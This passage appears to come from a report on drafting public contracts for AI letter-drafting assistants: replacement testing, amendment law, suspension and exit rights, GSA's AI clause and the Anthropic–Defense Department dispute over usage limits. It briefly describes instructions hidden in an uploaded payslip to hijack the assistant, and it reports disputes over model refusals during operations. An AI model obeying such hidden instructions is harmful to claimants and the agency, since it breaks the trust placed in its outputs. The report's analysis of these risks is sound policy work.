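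Passing the error test shows, at 95% confidence, that a model meets the agency's original limit of two wrong refusals in 1,000 drafts. At ten minutes a draft, the test takes 525 hours. A good model that wrongly refuses one claimant in 3,000 would fail it about 9% of the time. Even if all six replacements were that good, at least one would have a 43% chance of failing, so the agency should expect to use the clause that covers a failed test.

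For the comparison with the first model, the agency has to keep that model's drafts from the acceptance test, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by the second year. Officers also need to leave out any old file for which a change in the law has altered the correct decision. A full plan would also set separate error limits for different groups of claimants.

The next table applies the plan to six invented replacements.

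| Replacement | What happens | Result under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | A later version from the same developer makes one wrong refusal in the test | Qualifies |
| Second | The next version can read photographs, but the integrator leaves that function off; the model makes two wrong refusals | Qualifies |
| Third | The integrator wants a newer version to read photographs of payslips | Fresh decision: new kind of input |
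| Fourth | The integrator switches to a cheaper model from another developer | Fresh decision: another company would receive claimants' files |
| Fifth | The new developer releases an update, which makes one wrong refusal | Qualifies, if the agency extended the plan to this developer when it approved the fourth model |
| Sixth | A new version makes no wrong refusals but adds advice about debts to 200 drafts | Fresh decision: new topic in the letters |

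A qualifying model must also pass the comparison with its predecessors. The examples are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the plan's wording. If the plan allowed "any later model", the fourth replacement would also qualify, and claimants' files could go to a company that the agency had never examined. If it allowed only bug fixes, even the first replacement might need a new decision.

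The agency can still approve a model that needs a fresh decision. It could approve the third model with the photograph function off and test that function later. The sixth is harder to decide on because it has the best score on the error test but also gives advice about debts. The advice might help some claimants, but benefits officers may not know whether it is sound. The agency could tell the integrator to suppress the advice through the system prompt and then run the test again on new files, or it could hire debt advisers to check the advice.

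For the three models that qualify, the plan saves the parties from bargaining over the test, its price and the pass mark while a withdrawal date approaches, though the agency still has just as much to read. It may also reduce legal trouble, because the law can limit how far a public body may amend a contract after signing. But if the developer withdraws the fifth model before the agency has decided about the debt advice, the agency will need a right to suspend the assistant.

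## Amending, suspending or ending the contract when its terms no longer fit

Suppose the contract does give the agency a right to suspend, and the agency uses it on the day the developer withdraws the fifth model. Caseworkers go back to writing letters by hand. The integrator charges $60,000 a month ($2.16 million over three years) for "the letter service", and the contract has no term on whether the agency owes this fee while the assistant is off. The integrator offers to move the assistant to another developer's model for $300,000, but the contract has no term covering such a move either.

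### What a court would add

Courts are cautious about filling gaps in a contract. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American common law, a court supplies a reasonable term when the parties have left out one that is essential to determining their rights and duties. English judges imply a term only if the contract would make no practical sense without it, or if it is too obvious to need stating. An American court might well decide that the agency owes nothing for letters that nobody drafted, while an English court might find that the contract works either way and leave the fee as written.

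Under American law, every contract also carries a duty of good faith that limits how a party may use its discretion. An agency that suspended the assistant only to save money might breach that duty. English law has no such general duty.

The integrator might argue that the withdrawal excuses it from performing at all. American law allows this if an event makes performance impracticable and both sides had assumed that the event would not happen. Higher costs alone are rarely enough. English law is at least as strict. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months but took 22 months because it could not find enough workers. The House of Lords held it to the agreed price.

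French and German courts can adapt a contract after an unforeseeable change, but American courts hardly ever do. The famous exception is *Alcoa v. Essex* (1980), about a long contract to process aluminium under a price formula that the economist Alan Greenspan had helped to design. Electricity prices rose much faster than the formula allowed for, and Alcoa faced a loss of more than $75 million. A federal judge rewrote the formula. The parties settled before the appeal court ruled, and few judges have followed his example.

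None of this suits the benefits agency well. Developers withdraw models so often that a court would probably find a withdrawal foreseeable, and excusing the integrator would leave the agency with no assistant. A ruling may also take years, while the agency has to send letters to 200 claimants every working day.

### Who decides in the meantime

Until a court rules, the decision belongs to whoever holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide every use of an asset that the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that owning an asset means holding these rights. For the letter assistant, they are divided among three parties. The developer decides when to withdraw a model, the integrator chooses the system prompt and the replacement, and the agency decides whether to send the letters. If the contract doesn't cover the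 situation, the agency's main power is to stop sending them.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applied the idea to public services, especially prisons. A private contractor can keep the money from any saving that its contract doesn't forbid. It earns more from improving quality only if the government agrees to pay for the improvement, so it has a strong reason to cut costs even when this harms quality. An integrator with a fixed fee could choose a cheaper model that passes the tests but handles unusual files badly.

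The agency could add a clause such as "The agency shall decide any question about the assistant that this contract leaves open." Bidders would raise their prices to cover the risk, and the clause wouldn't bind the developer.

Dependence on the other party also affects the bargaining. Suppose moving to another developer's model costs the integrator $150,000, but hiring a new firm to rebuild the assistant would cost the agency $450,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than ending the contract. If they split the gain evenly, the agency pays $300,000, twice what the work costs. If the agency had asked bidders to price this change during the tender, competition might have pushed the price close to $150,000.

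Courts stop only the crudest version of this, in which one side demands more money for the same work. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen signed on in San Francisco for $50 or $60 for the season plus two cents a salmon. Once in Alaska, where their employer could not replace them in time, they stopped work and demanded $100. The superintendent agreed, but an appeals court refused to enforce the promise because the men had offered nothing new in return. The integrator does offer something new, so a court would probably let its $300,000 stand.

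A buyer can also exploit a supplier's dependence. Suppose the integrator spent $400,000 connecting the assistant to the agency's case files, work that is no use to any other customer, and that running the assistant costs $40,000 a month. Once that money is spent, the integrator would accept a monthly fee of $45,000 rather than lose the contract. At $5,000 a month above running costs, it would need 80 months to recover its investment. US agencies also have a standard right to end a contract for convenience, which makes a demand for such a low fee more credible.

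GSA has much more leverage over its suppliers than one benefits agency has. Its Multiple Award Schedule is a set of standing contracts from which agencies order. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), firms on the schedule would have had 60 days to accept the March draft of GSA's AI clause or lose their place. MeriTalk reports that the final clause will reach these firms through a "mass modification", which offers every holder the same amendment. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gives 6 November 2026 as the planned date for the schedule's next refresh. Uniform terms avoid a lot of separate negotiation, but a firm that earns most of its income through the schedule has little choice about signing.

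### Why a public agency cannot simply agree

Two private firms could simply agree on $300,000 for the amendment, but a public agency also has to consider the bidders who lost. Suppose one of them bid $2.3 million for a system that could already run on two developers' models. It lost to a bid of $2.16 million, and the winner will now receive $2.46 million. If agencies could freely agree to such amendments, a firm could win with a low bid and make its profit on the changes.

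In an ordinary fixed-price contract, a US contracting officer can order certain changes without the contractor's consent. The standard clause for services, Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) 52.243-1, lets the officer change the description of the services within the contract's general scope. The contractor must keep working and can claim an "equitable adjustment" of the price. Owners have a similar right to order changes under the architects' standard forms.

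Agencies usually buy AI under the rules for commercial products and services. The long-standing text of one of those rules, FAR 52.212-4, allows changes to the terms only by written agreement of both parties. The AI clause "supplements, and does not replace or modify" FAR 52.212-4, according to Mondaq, so an agency that wants a stricter error limit halfway through the contract should expect to need the integrator's signature. GSA has used an overhauled version of the commercial rules since 3 November 2025, so an agency should check the wording in the contract it signed.

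The March draft also limited which terms an agency and its contractor could change by agreement. When the agency placed an order, they could revise the terms on data rights, privacy, data export and change notices, but not those on incident reports, evaluation and suspension. An agency under pressure to get a system running therefore could not agree to drop those protections.

Even if both parties sign a change, a competitor can demand a new competition if the change goes beyond the scope of the original one. In the leading case, *AT&T v. WilTel* (1993), GSA had added circuits with 28 times the capacity of the lines in its original telephone contract, and WilTel, a rival, protested. The appeals court asked whether bidders would have expected such a change when they competed. It allowed the change, pointing to a clause in the original contract that invited service improvements. A contractor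 can also treat a change as a breach if the agency orders one so drastic that it amounts to a different contract, which lawyers call a cardinal change.

### Limits in the EU and the UK

EU and UK law set numerical limits on what a public buyer may change in a contract without a new competition. The table gives the main grounds for such changes in Article 72 of EU Directive 2014/24 and in the UK's Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in February 2025.

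| Ground for the change | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The original documents provide for it | Any value, if the review clause is "clear, precise and unequivocal" | Any value, if the contract provides for it unambiguously |
| The buyer needs extra services and cannot sensibly change supplier | Up to 50% of the original value for each change | Up to 50% |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances | Up to 50% for each change | Up to 50% |
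| A risk that the buyer named in its tender notice has materialised | No such ground | Up to 50% |
| The change is small | Under 10% for goods and services or 15% for building works, and below the value at which the directive applies | Up to 10% or 15%, with all such changes together below the Act's threshold |
| The change is not "substantial" | Any value | Any value, but changing the contract's length by more than 10% is substantial |

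Suppose a European agency faces the same problem in euros. The €300,000 move is 14% of the contract's value, too much to count as a small change. Even at €200,000, or 9%, it would exceed the €140,000 threshold at which the directive applies to central government services in 2026. The agency can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the withdrawal of a model. It might argue that only the present integrator could do the work without serious cost and disruption, but a competitor could dispute that. The agency also can't safely call the change insubstantial, because under Article 72 a change is substantial if it would have let another bidder win, or if it shifts the economic balance towards the supplier in a way the contract didn't provide for.

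A review clause would avoid this argument. It could read, "If the developer withdraws the model, the integrator shall move the assistant to another developer's model that passes the tests in Annex B, at the price stated in its tender." Changes made under a review clause have no limit on value, but they may not alter the overall nature of the contract. Here, competition sets the price. A predetermined change plan can serve as a review clause if the agency publishes it with the tender documents. "The parties may amend this contract as AI develops" would probably not qualify, because it leaves open what may change and when.

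The EU's Court of Justice applied these ideas strictly to a failed technology project in *Finn Frogne* (2016), under an earlier directive. Denmark had ordered a communications system for its emergency services for 527 million kroner. After delays, Denmark and the supplier settled on a much smaller system and some servers for about 85 million kroner, and a competitor complained. The court held that such a large change needed a new competition, even though it ended a real dispute, unless the original documents had provided for adjustments. Shrinking a contract can also break the rules because a smaller job might have attracted other bidders.

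The UK's ground for known risks is the most interesting for AI because the Act lets a buyer name a risk in its tender notice even though it cannot yet write terms to deal with it. This fits the situation Hart and Moore described, in which parties can foresee an event but not how it will affect them. The agency might write that a new model may give advice on topics for which the agency has no tests. If this happens, the agency may change the contract, provided that neither party caused the problem, the contract no longer works satisfactorily and a separate new contract would not be in the public interest. The change must go no further than necessary. Buyers must also publish a notice before making most changes, so outsiders can see what happened.

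### Relying on the relationship

Businesses often ignore their contracts. Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). One packaging manufacturer had checked its records and found that it had no legally binding agreement on terms for 60% to 75% of its orders in the mid-1950s. When something went wrong, people telephoned each other and worked it out. They seldom sued, because they wanted to keep trading.

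*A New Approach to Contracts* (Frydlinger, Hart and Vitasek, 2019) proposes writing this attitude into an enforceable "formal relational contract". The parties agree on shared goals and on principles such as reciprocity, loyalty and equity, and set up regular meetings to apply them to new problems. If the letter assistant's model became unavailable, the integrator would show the agency its real costs, and the two would look for a fair way to share them.

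Frydlinger and Vitasek's best-known example is Dell's contract with FedEx, which handled returned computers and repairs. After years of friction under a conventional contract, the companies wrote a relational one, and within two years they had reduced costs by 42% and scrap by 67%. Public bodies can use the method too, as a Canadian health authority did with its hospital doctors. However, these are success stories with no comparison group, and Frydlinger and Vitasek advise organisations on such contracts. Dell and FedEx might have found many of the savings under any contract that made them talk to each other.

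The method also depends on the prospect of future orders, which public buyers can't freely offer. Macaulay's businessmen behaved well partly to win those orders, but a public agency has to put its next contract out to tender and usually cannot prefer a firm just because it was pleasant to deal with. At most, it can count documented past performance, where the rules allow.

The bigger objection concerns accountability. If the parties agree at a monthly meeting to tolerate three wrong refusals in 1,000 drafts instead of two, a claimants' group will find that as hard to check as a deal made by telephone. Publishing the minutes would help, but the error limit should stay in the contract. Relational terms suit questions such as how the parties investigate a fault or share the cost of an unusual re-test.

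English courts have moved some way in this direction even without special wording in the contract. In *Amey v Birmingham* (2018), a contractor with a 25-year contract for the city's roads argued that inaccurate data from the start of the contract limited the work it had to do. The Court of Appeal found for the city. Lord Justice Jackson added that parties to such a long contract should behave reasonably and not exploit oddities in the text to disrupt the project.

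### When a flexible price causes resentment

Hart had arrived at relational contracts through a theory he published with Moore in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), which gives a reason to keep some terms rigid even when both sides expect change. Each party uses the contract to judge what it deserves. A party that gets less than that feels cheated and does grudging work, which Hart and Moore call shading. A court cannot punish shading because the work still meets the contract's written terms.

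Suppose the contract allows the integrator's fee for a re-test to be anywhere from $20,000 to $60,000. The agency feels entitled to the lowest fee and the integrator to the highest, so whatever the fee, their combined disappointment is $40,000. If each dollar of disappointment leads to 25 cents' worth of shading, they lose $10,000 between them. A fixed fee of $40,000 avoids this loss because it gives neither side a reason to feel cheated, but the integrator will resist a re-test that costs it $70,000.

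Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*. Participants played buyers and sellers. A buyer could offer a fixed price, or a range from which to choose the price later, and sellers competed for the contract. The seller's cost was then low in four cases out of five and high in the rest. A fixed-price contract produced no trade when the cost was high. After a trade, the seller chose between normal and low quality.

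Low quality cost the seller slightly more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never have chosen it. Yet sellers chose it in about a quarter of trades under the flexible contracts and about 6% under fixed prices. Many buyers offered a fixed price even though it ruled out some profitable trades.

In a related 2009 experiment, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that a contract worked as a reference point only when its terms came from competition. This is a good reason to ask bidders to price foreseeable changes during the tender. An integrator that named its own fee for a re-test while competing against rivals has less reason to resent it later. The evidence comes from a laboratory game with a single, simple choice of quality, so the figures don't apply to software engineers.

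### Taking in rules that do not exist yet

A contract can also adapt without an amendment if it incorporates rules written later. The requirement "correct under the law in force on the day it goes out" does this for benefits law. GSA's March draft did something similar for AI policy. It required contractors, on request, to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems implemented later AI directives from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) "to the maximum extent possible".

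This would keep an old contract up to date with new safety policy, which is valuable in a field that changes every few months. However, OMB belongs to the same government as the buyer, so the buyer's side would be writing the contractor's future duties, and a bidder could not know what those duties would cost. A directive might require a new line in a monthly report, or it might force the integrator to change developers.

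The duty would also let a later directive weaken a safeguard as easily as strengthen one. This is plausible, because the same draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce output on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The parties could also dispute how much effort the duty requires, because it combines "commercial efforts" with "the maximum extent possible".

The agency could keep the benefit and limit the risk with a clause like this: "The integrator shall carry out any later directive on AI safety within 60 days, at its own cost up to $20,000 a year. Above that sum, the parties shall use the hourly rates in the tender. No such change shall enter service until it passes the tests in Annex B." In Europe, the agency would also have to check that the wording was precise enough to count as a review clause.

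### After a harmful update

Suppose the assistant now runs on the new developer's model, and an update makes it misread the files of people with two employers. A caseworker finds three wrong refusals in one morning. The agency has no time to negotiate, so it needs rights it can use without the other party's agreement.

First, the agency can test the system, because GSA's final clause keeps the March draft's right to run automated assessments. That draft also required contractors to supply tools and interfaces for running these tests on the live system, which would let an agency try several hundred two-employer files overnight without asking for help. MeriTalk reports that when a system uses intermediate steps, such as looking up documents, the final clause also requires it to make a summary of the recorded steps available. The summary might show which payslip the assistant read, but it would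 not explain the model's internal reasoning.

According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA narrowed its right to keep these tests secret in June, when it proposed to disclose a benchmark only if it cited the results to justify an adverse action. The Association for Competitive Technology still objected that undisclosed evaluations, combined with liability for decommissioning costs, made contracts look unstable to suppliers. An integrator needs to see a fault to repair it, so the agency can solve most of this problem by handing over the failed drafts and withholding the other test files for the re-test.

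The government can also suspend use of the model, and FedScoop reports that the final text lets it do so "at any time". Both drafts had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", so an integrator could have argued that three bad letters were not a performance issue, or that it had already dealt with the problem. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the firmer wording because AI tools "can often behave in unexpected ways".

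The agency may not have enough staff to use its right to suspend the assistant. If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to write a letter and 10 minutes to check one the assistant has drafted, suspending the assistant adds about 67 hours of work a day, which would take eight or nine extra people. If one letter in 20 concerns a person with two employers, suspending the assistant for only those letters adds a little over three hours. The agency's order should therefore allow partial suspension. It should also settle the fee: "The agency shall pay nothing for letters that it withholds from the assistant after a failed test, and half the normal fee if it suspends for any other reason." The half fee protects the integrator from an agency that uses suspension as a bargaining tool.

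It is less clear whether the integrator must report the problem as an incident. According to The Legal 500, GSA's final clause requires contractors to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, provide daily updates until it is over, and preserve evidence for 90 days. The clause covers incidents that may affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of government data. The draft letters are government data, so the agency could argue that a wrong refusal damages their integrity. But security specialists normally use "integrity" to mean that nobody has improperly altered the data, and here the model only wrote a bad letter. The seven-day duty to report weaker safeguards or performance fits better, but it is slower.

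The agency can add its own sentence: "A wrong refusal that reaches a claimant is an incident." It should also extend the 90-day period for keeping records. A claimant may not learn of the mistake until she applies again the following year, and by then the integrator may have deleted the records she needs.

### Leaving, and taking the records along

If the integrator can't fix the fault, the agency may want to end the contract for cause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft required written notice and a chance to put things right before termination. That is reasonable as long as the assistant stays suspended in the meantime, because otherwise the faulty model would keep drafting letters.

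The March draft made contractors liable for reasonable decommissioning costs only if the agency ended the contract because the contractor had failed to follow the "unbiased AI principles". A supplier might not have owed these costs if its model had refused eligible people simply because it made errors. FedScoop reports that GSA's final clause caps liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

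The cap then depends heavily on how the agency places its orders. If it buys all three years in one order of $2.16 million, the cap is $540,000. If it places a separate order of $720,000 each year, the cap falls to $180,000. If removing the assistant and moving the files costs $300,000, the agency could recover all of it under the single order but would lose $120,000 under annual orders. However, annual orders make it easier to leave without proving a breach, so the agency has to weigh that benefit against the lower cap.

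Decommissioning costs don't include what claimants lost. The clause supplements the general commercial terms, so the agency presumably keeps its ordinary remedies for breach, but it may struggle to prove a loss of its own if it underpaid benefits. The agency would do better to require the integrator to pay for finding and rechecking the affected cases. Federal suppliers risk harsher penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for government money. Mondaq's analysis of the March draft warned of triple damages and a penalty for every invoice, because OMB had called compliance material to payment.

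Exit terms are useful even if the agency stays. Suppose a right to export its files, instructions and test results in a usable form reduces the agency's cost of hiring a new firm from $450,000 to $250,000. In the earlier bargain over moving to another model, the price under an even split would then fall from $300,000 to $200,000, saving the agency $100,000.

The March draft required all government data to be exported in open formats such as JSON, with enough structure to rebuild it in another system. According to The Legal 500, the final clause also requires contractors to support migration in open or standard formats and forbids restrictions that would materially impair it. At the end of the contract, contractors must delete the government's data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing.

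The agency could easily lose its evidence at this point. The March draft included metadata and logs in "Data Outputs", which made them government data, but Mondaq reports that GSA excluded both from the definition in the final clause. The record of which model version drafted which letter is metadata, and without it the agency can't tell which claimants received letters from the faulty model. An integrator could hand over every letter, comply with the export terms and still keep or discard the version records. The agency should list those records by name in its order and check that it can read the exported copy before letting the integrator delete anything.

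## Handling a change in what the system is used for

The version records show which model drafted each letter, but not what the agency's managers did with the draft. Suppose the managers start using drafts in the second year to choose claims for fraud checks. The model, the system prompt and the filters stay the same, so the integrator has nothing to report and the agency has no new model to test. But claimants now face a risk that neither party considered when signing the contract.

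### How an unchanged model becomes unsafe

The acceptance test counted wrong refusals. Using the drafts to check for fraud introduces a different error, unfounded suspicion, which nobody has measured. Suppose 1% of the agency's 50,000 claims a year are fraudulent, and the drafts express doubt about 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Investigators who follow up every doubtful draft will find 450 fraudulent claims and question 2,475 honest claimants. About 85% of the people they investigate will be honest. The drafts are no worse than they were last year, but a doubtful sentence that a caseworker could once delete in seconds now starts an investigation.

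A change in who uses the system can increase harm even if its purpose stays the same. If a model drafts decisions for 50,000 claimants a year and wrongly refuses two in every 1,000, it produces 100 wrong refusals. Experienced caseworkers who catch 90% of them would let 10 through, while temporary staff who catch 25% would let 75 through.

New powers also change what an attacker can gain. If someone hides instructions in an uploaded payslip, the worst result today is probably a strange draft that a caseworker throws away. Once the assistant can release payments, the same trick is worth money, so more people will try it.

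### Four ways to limit use

A contract can deal with new uses in several ways, and they differ mainly in who decides about a use that nobody foresaw.

| Term | Example | Who decides about an unforeseen use |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted uses | "The agency may use the assistant only to draft letters that a caseworker approves." | Both parties, because the agency needs an amendment |
| List of prohibited uses | "The agency shall not use the assistant to select claimants for investigation." | The agency |
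| Supplier's usage policy | "The agency shall follow the developer's usage policy, as revised from time to time." | The developer |
| Any lawful use | "The agency may use the assistant for any lawful purpose." | The agency, unless a court or legislature stops it |

A list of permitted uses is the safest option for claimants. It rules out fraud checks even if nobody thought of them, but the agency must also ask before it does something harmless, such as translating letters into Spanish. With a list of prohibited uses, the agency doesn't have to ask, but the list covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. The developer can change a usage policy overnight to address a new danger, but can also use it to forbid something the agency depends on. "Any lawful use" gives the agency the most freedom but protects claimants no more than the law does.

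### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

In 2026, a disagreement over these terms went to court. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the department had awarded the developer Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It was an "other transaction", a kind of agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules, in which the parties negotiate their own limits and procedure for disputes. Anthropic's model, Claude, also ran on classified networks inside a system from the contractor Palantir. Anthropic says its contracts with the department never included use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

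In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. His memo also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman notes that this wording can cover a model's built-in refusals as well as contract terms.

Anthropic refused to give up its two limits. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on two statutes. The military reportedly kept using Claude in its operations in Iran.

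Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal district court in California found that the designation under one statute was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one.

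The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The California court read its statute as requiring a bad motive and found none. The majority in Washington held that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only a reasonable finding of risk, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent too. As evidence of risk, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation.

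The ruling also matters to anyone buying a model that can change. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Nearly every developer that maintains its own model has trained it and could update it, so this alone does little to distinguish a risky supplier from an ordinary one.

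Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

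In the meantime, a federal contractor that built its product on Claude may have to replace the model because of a dispute it had no part in. It would then need a re-test by the agency and a price for the move, just as it would if the developer had withdrawn the model.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours after Hegseth's announcement. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". When Tillipman wrote about it in March, OpenAI had disclosed only parts of the text and had not said what kind of contract it was.

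The disclosed wording allows any lawful use. It then refers to existing law and department policy on the most disputed subjects, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI says these references mean the rules "as they exist today". If so, the contract would still bind the department to its present policy on autonomous weapons even if it relaxed that policy next year. But the department could still change how it interprets the rules.

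Altman announced amendments on 2 March, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and some users had boycotted OpenAI. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

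Tillipman doubts that the surveillance term adds much. The reference to applicable laws may leave the department to decide what the term forbids, and the word "intentionally" makes it debatable whether the term covers information that turns up by accident. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign network and the answer includes profiles of 40 Americans. The department could say it never intended to watch them. A definition of "domestic surveillance" that covered foreseeable by-products would settle this case. The rule on intelligence agencies is easier to apply because it depends on who uses the system, not on what they intended.

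OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says the models run only in the cloud, where it can monitor use, update its filters and check that nobody crosses its limits. This could prevent a forbidden use, whereas a contractor that complains about a breach usually gets money months or years later. But the disclosed terms do not settle what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the filters may depend partly on the department's willingness to tolerate them.

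### What better drafting could have settled

The department argues that a supplier's discretionary policy gives a private company an open-ended veto over public functions. The company writes the policy, interprets it and can revise it, and voters cannot remove the people who do so. The point also applies outside the military. The benefits agency, for example, has a legal duty to tell claimants about its decisions, and a developer could interrupt that work by editing its terms of use. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that a department whose suppliers develop weapons cannot rely on software whose terms forbid weapons development. His remarks are quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage.

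The supplier argues that the law does not yet cover what these systems can do. Legislators wrote many surveillance rules when a person had to read the records, which limited how many people an agency could watch. A model could combine scattered records on millions of people, including records that an official may lawfully read one at a time. Until legislators decide whether to allow this, a contract that allows "any lawful use" may permit it by default.

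Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's petition in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no developer can keep a safety promise if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. They also said the department had announced its conclusion before supplying its reasons.

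Some of this was a drafting problem. Michael said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management, while Anthropic's public position concerned two uses. An agreed list of prohibited uses, with definitions, would show which description is right. For example, the parties could define a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without a person's approval of that target. They could also fix which version of the usage policy applies, bar the supplier from cutting off service during an operation, and agree on several months of continued service while the department finds a replacement.

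If the supplier limits autonomous weapons because it is worried that the model makes too many mistakes, the limit could become a safety requirement with a test, and the supplier would lift it once the model passed. Passing a test would not justify lifting the limit on mass surveillance, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective without making it more acceptable.

No definition would have resolved the main disagreement, which was about who should decide. The best evidence is that the department accepted limits on similar subjects from OpenAI within days. Tillipman attributes the different treatment to who had the power to interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep that power, while OpenAI's terms leave it with the government. Using a neutral arbitrator could have divided the power, but Hegseth's memo left little room for any limit beyond the law.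 A contract also could not have removed the statutory powers he used against Anthropic.

A supplier has no public mandate to settle what the law leaves open, and a department is a poor judge of the limits on its own conduct. Legislation would answer both objections, but it takes time, and the buyer has to sign a contract before then.

### Lawful purposes and refusals in the GSA clause

GSA published its first draft clause three days after Hegseth's formal determination. Mondaq describes the clause as turning the department's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor. The draft required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the developer.

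For the benefits agency, the licence would have covered fraud checks from the first day, without the integrator's consent. The ban on refusals also fitted poorly with how refusals work. Under the ban, contractors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal that the developer had trained into the model would apparently breach the rule, yet nobody would have to remove it. An integrator could more easily switch off a separate filter, but that filter might be the one that stops the assistant from following instructions hidden in a payslip, and it might well count as discretionary if the developer adopted it as a matter of policy.

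An agency and its contractor could revise the licence in an order, so a careful agency could have agreed to a narrower use.

In June, GSA replaced the broad licence with a narrower one. According to Crowell & Moring, the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the model's commercially available features. The contractors' association PSC welcomed the change. GSA's final clause probably keeps the narrower licence, since Mondaq lists three changes to intellectual property terms after June and none widens it. The ban on refusals was in the same licence paragraph as the "any lawful" wording, so it was probably removed too, but an agency should check the final text before relying on this.

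*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause still takes precedence over suppliers' own terms. That precedence has less effect under a narrow licence. If an order covers only letters, a usage policy that forbids fraud scoring doesn't conflict with it.

The narrower licence protects suppliers, and it may also protect claimants by accident. If the purpose stated in the order is "drafting letters for approval by a caseworker", managers who want to use drafts for fraud checks need a new agreement, which gives somebody a reason to ask what could go wrong. With a broader purpose, such as "support for benefits administration", they can probably go ahead without one. The description of the purpose is therefore a safety requirement, even if the purchasing team considers it background.

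### When the assistant decides claims

In the third year, the agency is short of staff and wants the assistant to decide claims as well as draft the letters. A manager might reasonably call this a small step, because the model has passed every test and caseworkers now correct few of its drafts.

The tests don't support letting the assistant decide alone. With experienced caseworkers reviewing its decisions, 10 of its 100 wrong refusals a year reached claimants. If it decides alone, all 100 will take effect. To show that the assistant on its own wrongly refuses no more than 10 people in 50,000, the agency would need 15,000 test decisions without an error. Checking them at ten minutes each would take officers 2,500 hours, almost five times the work of the test in the change plan.

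The acceptance limit also did not cover wrong grants, because a caseworker could correct them before anyone was paid. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants five claims in 1,000, at $6,000 each. The agency would mistakenly pay out $1.5 million a year, and might later demand the money back from people who had spent it in good faith.

The agency loses several safeguards when caseworkers stop reviewing the letters. It can no longer use their corrections to detect changes in the model, and after a year it may not have enough trained people to take over if it suspends the assistant. The integrator's duties may not expand to cover the new use, because GSA's final clause, according to MeriTalk, requires means of human oversight "for the contracted use case", which so far is a letter that a caseworker approves.

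The new use may also change the agency's legal position. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a user that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the letter assistant was only a preparatory tool, a European agency that let it decide claims could take on those duties once the high-risk rules apply. The rules on amending public contracts also matter, because the original bidders competed only to supply a system that drafts letters.

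The contract should therefore require a new assessment when any of these events occurs:

| Event | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| New purpose | "The agency uses any output for a purpose that Annex A does not list." |
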